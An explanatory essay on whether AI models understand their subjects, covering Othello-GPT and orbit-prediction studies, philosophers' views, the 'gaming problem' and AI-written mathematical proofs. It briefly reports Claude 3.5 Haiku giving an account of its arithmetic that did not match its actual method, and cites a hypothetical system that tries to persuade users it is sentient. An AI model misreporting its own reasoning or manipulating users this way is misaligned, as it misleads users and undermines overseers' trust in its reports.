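The test in the fourth column is strict because all 30 continuations must pass. If each passed 95% of the time independently, all 30 would pass only 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% of the time. But Vafa and colleagues report that the number of continuations made little difference, so the test's strictness probably explains only a small part of the failure.

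A low score may also have a different cause from the one it suggests. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) re-examined a network trained on taxi routes and moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer. The score for treating two routes to the same intersection alike fell from 98% to 17%, although a probe could still read the correct intersection after both routes in 99.8% of conditions. The network apparently had the right location when the test began but lost it as it continued the route.

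Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the routes that the network trained on random routes generated for 6,400 pairs of points. Their program added a street only when a route couldn't follow real ones. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets in between. Random errors did not explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to Manhattan. The drawing shows what Manhattan would have to look like for the network's routes to work, but it does not show that the network contains such a map, just as bad directions do not show that the person giving them is imagining streets that would make them correct.

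Detours are a more practical test. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's turn with another legal one. These are the percentages of routes that were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest in traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

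The network with the impossible streets handled detours well. The two trained on efficient routes failed almost completely when one turn in ten was changed, and their training data had included few examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn. The training data made a similar difference in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games treated identical boards alike 98% of the time, and the version trained on championship games never did. Yet Li and colleagues had used a probe to read the board from the championship version with about 91% accuracy. A fairly accurate probe therefore does not guarantee that a network uses the information consistently.

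Large language models can be inconsistent in the same way. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about where three people are sitting, and it solved all of them. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it gave the same judgments about further clues for both sets only 21% of the time.

### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicted their positions well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

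F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

The force F depends on the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them, while G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned something like Newton's law. They trained one on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet at each point. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so no network could infer the mass from the path. They therefore supplied two correct forces from each system in the test.

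A separate program searched for a formula that fitted the network's answers and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including the nonsensical F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). When the answers came instead from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law all five times.

The researchers also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining forces without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, though these models can state Newton's law. Anyone who guessed that the numbers were forces could have calculated the rest from one of them, because only the distance changes within one system. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and the models may have failed to recognize the numbers as forces rather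 than failed to apply the law.

The same study's Othello results suggest that networks represent only enough of the board to find the legal moves. When one had to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. On new tasks with very few examples, a transformer (the type of network used in GPT models) trained on Othello was no more likely than an untrained one to treat identical boards alike. But in another test, the trained transformer learned to identify which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained one. Learning to predict moves had evidently taught it something about the board that it could use for another task.

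Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to learn gravity partly to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones, and it never fully learned which were close together. Gravity depends on distance, so the network could hardly calculate the force without accurate distances.

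Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, with some random noise added so that small errors would not build up. A network that could see 100 earlier positions represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, so it seems to have worked more like Kepler. A network that could see only two positions represented the force almost perfectly. This is less surprising than it sounds. For a short time step Δt,

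next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The network found the force because the researchers left it little else to find. It already had both positions, so it only had to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The researchers' evidence also comes from probes rather than edits, and the Kepler-like network made better predictions. Still, the study shows that one network's failure is not enough to determine what this type of network can learn.

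### What philosophers make of it

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that such findings make it increasingly hard to maintain that language models merely imitate, provided that a theory of understanding explains why the findings matter. They distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first, a network connects different appearances of the same thing, such as a bridge's name in several languages. At the second, it tracks a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does. At the third, it replaces memorised cases with a procedure that connects them. For example, a small network learning to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours first memorised the sums in its training data and only much later developed a method that also worked for new sums.

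Beckmann and Queloz add that networks, unlike people, use several different mechanisms at once. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. The model got the right answer. But when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, which was not the method it had used.

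*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses a bolder inference by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who took Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build world models and so, in a qualified sense, understand the world. The paper accepts that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. But a system may reason well with a map it already has and still be unable to make another. The paper also cites Gupta and Pruthi, who asked in 2025 whether representing states and the changes between them is enough to capture an explanation. In Othello, a disc in a corner is valuable because the opponent can never trap it. A network could track every disc without representing that reason.

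### How much a look inside can settle

Researchers have also found representations in full-sized language models that have been shown to affect what the models write. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that, when writing a rhyming couplet, activates possible rhyme words before it starts the second line. When the Anthropic researchers who found this suppressed the planned word or substituted another, the model usually wrote a line that led to a different ending. A reader could not tell from the couplet alone whether the model had planned the rhyme or come across it at the last moment.

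If editing a model's internal activations changes its output as expected, that can show that the model uses a particular piece of information for a task. Failing to find the information is much weaker evidence that it is missing. In 2022, linear probes for black and white discs suggested that Othello-GPT had no simple representation of the board. A year later, Nanda and colleagues found one by probing for "mine" and "yours", meaning whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

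Othello is also an unusually easy case because everyone agrees on what a complete representation of the board would contain. Researchers could look inside a language model for the number of syllables in a line of haiku, but nobody has a complete list of what else the model would have to represent to understand what a haiku is.

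## New proofs and other text that could not have been copied

We have no complete list of what a model must represent to understand a subject, so most of the evidence has to come from what it writes. There is strong reason to discount that evidence, because developers train language models on text by people who understood their subjects. A model that has learned to write like them may produce good explanations whether or not it understands anything.

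### Gaming the signs of feeling

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA, a language model he had been testing, might have the feelings it had described to him. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch replied that such descriptions lose their value as evidence, because LaMDA's training text contained plenty of information about which ones people find believable. Birch calls this the gaming problem. In a passage reprinted by YFile (2023), they write that the model need not intend to deceive anyone, since it only produces what a person might say in reply to the same prompt.

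Animals don't raise this problem because, as Birch explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, nobody has to worry that a mouse knows everything about what humans find persuasive.

Andrews and Birch also imagine a model that keeps returning to its own feelings, even when someone asks it for an advertisement. In an extract published by LSE (2023), they point out that a system that felt nothing might still try to convince users that it was sentient, because doing so could serve many objectives.

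The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed asking an AI about ideas that conscious beings grasp easily, such as a mind leaving its body. In the hardest version of the test, they would see whether the AI came up with such ideas unprompted. The answers count only if the AI did not learn them from people. According to Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*, they would "box in" the AI until the test was over, denying it the internet and any knowledge of the world, especially of consciousness and neuroscience.

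Existing language models can't take this test as intended, because their training text is full of novels, diaries and philosophy. A developer would have to train a new model on filtered text, and deleting every mention of consciousness would not be enough, because even a recipe that warns about burnt fingers reveals something about pain. Nautilus adds that a well-designed machine could, in principle, always fake its answers.

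### From feeling to understanding

The gaming problem is less serious for conceptual understanding than for pain. Many hoverflies have a wasp's yellow and black stripes, which help to keep birds away, so the stripes are not evidence of a sting. But if a hoverfly imitated wasps so thoroughly that it could sting, it would have a sting. A description of pain is like the stripes, because a system can produce it without being in pain. Using a concept correctly is more like stinging. If a model can classify, write, correct and explain haiku in any new case, then on the ability accounts of Hills and Brandom it understands haiku, even though it learned from people who already understood it, as pupils do.

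The problem remains for anything a model can learn without the wider ability, such as definitions, textbook examples and the phrases people use when explaining things. It also remains in full if, as Bourget argues, understanding involves conscious experience.

For abilities, the main question is whether the training text contained the answer, or something close enough to adapt. Schneider's box is more practical here because researchers can hold back one topic instead of all knowledge of the world. Li and colleagues did this on a small scale by holding back Othello games that began with C5.

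### How researchers look for copying

The simplest method is to ask questions written after the model's training data ended. In 2023 the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy competition problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones from the same website. The older problems were probably in its training data.

The answer to a newly written question may already have been published. In 2025 the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos looked up problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school pupils, and found close versions of several already online. The organisers of the First Proof challenge avoided this by choosing ten research problems that they had solved themselves but whose solutions they had not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which describes the company's attempts at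 all ten, points out that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

Another method is to alter a known problem, as Wu and colleagues did when they asked for drawings of upside-down houses. In 2025 Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 difficult maths problems in two ways. One set of changes left the original method usable, while the other changed the wording slightly so that the problem required a different method. On the second set, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points. Some models applied the old method anyway, which suggests that a model can memorise when to use a method as well as the answer. But the second set was also harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole fall.

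Researchers can also search the training data for long runs of words that appear in a model's output. Thomas McCoy and colleagues did this in 2021 with GPT-2 and found that it wrote many new sentences but sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. This method misses paraphrases. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions that the usual search for matching words would not have flagged, and its scores rose to about the level of GPT-4's. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most leading models because the developers keep it private.

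### Sixty-eight open problems

A correct proof seems to rule out copying, provided that nobody has proved the result before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems came from a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, so it had done a useful literature search rather than produced new proofs.

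Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI, later worked with Bloom on a more careful test. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he chose 68 of the 652 problems on his site that were still unsolved in August 2026, selecting ones he considered difficult and important. The first concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

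Five models each tried every problem once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. They had no internet access but could search an offline collection of mathematics papers. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four solved none.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Over all attempts, it solved five problems at least once:

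| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also failed in all 172 attempts at the remaining problems. The attempts cost more than $220,000 altogether, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. But its successes on problems 74 and 126 were evidently not flukes, since it solved both every time.

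Astra may have had some idea how to solve some of the other problems but failed to translate its solutions into Lean, which it also had to do. When an earlier OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines proved a known result that the written proof could cite.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). None of the models tested by then had training data from later than June, so none could have learned a solution published after August, though they could have learned the ideas behind it.

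### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Producing a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

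About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, barring a bug in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and a conjecture written in Lean without accounting for this may be trivially true or false. Mathematicians also have to judge whether the result matters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

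The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. These 17 are about 2% of the manuscripts, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because no one had yet independently checked many of the proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

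Nobody seems to have published a count of the results that outside mathematicians have confirmed. But Epoch lists many of its 68 problems as solved by this release, which is encouraging because Bloom chose the problems before OpenAI published the proofs.

Opinions of the writing vary more. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the citations of other people's work were better in the ones he looked at. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

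### Whether a new proof requires understanding

Some people argue that nobody could find a new proof of a hard theorem without understanding the concepts in it. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, with ten plausible moves at each step, only one of which leads to the result. There are then 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that had tried a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁰.

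The proof checker Lean checks only whether each step is valid, and most valid steps lead nowhere useful. If it also showed whether each step led toward the theorem, 2,000 trials would be enough to find a proof. Without that feedback, the model must have some way of telling which steps are promising, and on this view that ability is a large part of understanding the mathematics.

The opposing view, which has a good precedent, is that a program can find proofs by searching and checking, without understanding them. In 1933 the American mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". People worked on the question for decades without answering it. In 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that the three equations were enough after running for about eight days. EQP combined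 equations according to fixed rules and favoured short ones, and few people would say that it understood Boolean algebra.

EQP shows that a new, correct proof does not strictly require understanding, but it is less convincing as an explanation of what OpenAI's model did. EQP worked on problems that could be stated as equations, whereas the October results cover geometry, algebra, logic and computer science. Nearly all of them came from one agent responding to one prompt, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. A search method that works in so many fields must use a lot of information about them.

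The model could also have got that information by recombining published ideas. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result creative and elementary. Mathematicians combine known ideas too, and doing so still requires noticing that the ideas fit together. But if a model tries thousands of problems, it may mostly solve those that need only a combination of known ideas. We would then learn little from its successes about how it handles a problem that needs a new concept.

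The fact that a success was selected from many attempts is a weaker argument against understanding if the alternative is luck. If the odds of succeeding by luck were something like 1 in 10²⁰⁰, 4,000 attempts would make no practical difference. The number of failures is more useful for estimating how far the ability extends, which is one reason Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve.

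### Knowing that it is true and seeing why

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a large number of cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt that it was.

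In a more extreme example from 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to study whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The computer's proof took up 200 terabytes. It is correct, but nobody can learn from reading it why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

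The papers by OpenAI's model explain little, but an unreadable paper is fairly weak evidence that its author lacks understanding. Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in the usual formal style. He obviously understood his theorems, yet others found that the papers did not convey his way of thinking, and many left the field. An unreadable paper also gives us little reason to credit its author with any understanding beyond what finding the proof required.

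An explanation can also fail to match the proof. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, in which case the mismatch is harmless. Otherwise, the paper would resemble Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had carried the one in a sum it had done another way.

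For now, people do much of the explaining. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain problems, and published a Lean proof. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams will lead a group that checks the proof and works out how to explain it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

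### Tests that would separate the two

One useful test of understanding is to ask someone to adapt a familiar proof, such as the proof that √2 is irrational. Suppose √2 were a fraction a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a must be even. Writing a as 2c gives b² = 2c², so b must be even too, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction was in lowest terms. Someone who understands this proof can adapt it to √3 and explain why it does not work for √4. If a² = 4b², a is still even, but substituting 2c for a gives only b² = c², which does not force b to be even.

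An examiner could do the same with a new proof by changing one condition so that the theorem becomes false, then asking the model which step fails. The model should have no access to Lean and too little time for a long search. If it found the original proof mainly by trying things and checking them, it should do badly. The examiner should include some changes that leave the theorem true, so that a model can't pass by always claiming that a step fails.

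Mathematicians often have a good idea of which statements related to a theorem are true before they can prove them, and researchers could test whether a model does too. The model could give probabilities for 100 such statements, and researchers could compare these with proofs that people or models found later. A proof checker can't help with these predictions, so good ones would suggest that the model knew something general about the subject. Researchers would have to choose statements whose truth or falsity was not obvious from their wording.

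Researchers could test an explanation by giving it to students or other models and seeing whether it helped them solve related problems. One group would get the model's one-page explanation, another the full proof, and a third an explanation by a mathematician. If readers of the model's page could extend the result and readers of the full proof could not, the page would convey the kind of understanding that Thurston wanted mathematicians to share. The related problems would have to be new, or the model might have taken its explanation from a paper that already covered them.

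The manuscripts without Lean proofs offer a partial test of how much the model depends on a checker. If mathematicians find that nearly all of these proofs are correct, the model must be fairly good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones without Lean. If many are wrong, the model may have relied heavily on Lean to get the others right. For a fair comparison, the mathematicians would have to check a random sample, because the results that OpenAI managed to formalise may have been easier or more carefully written than the rest.
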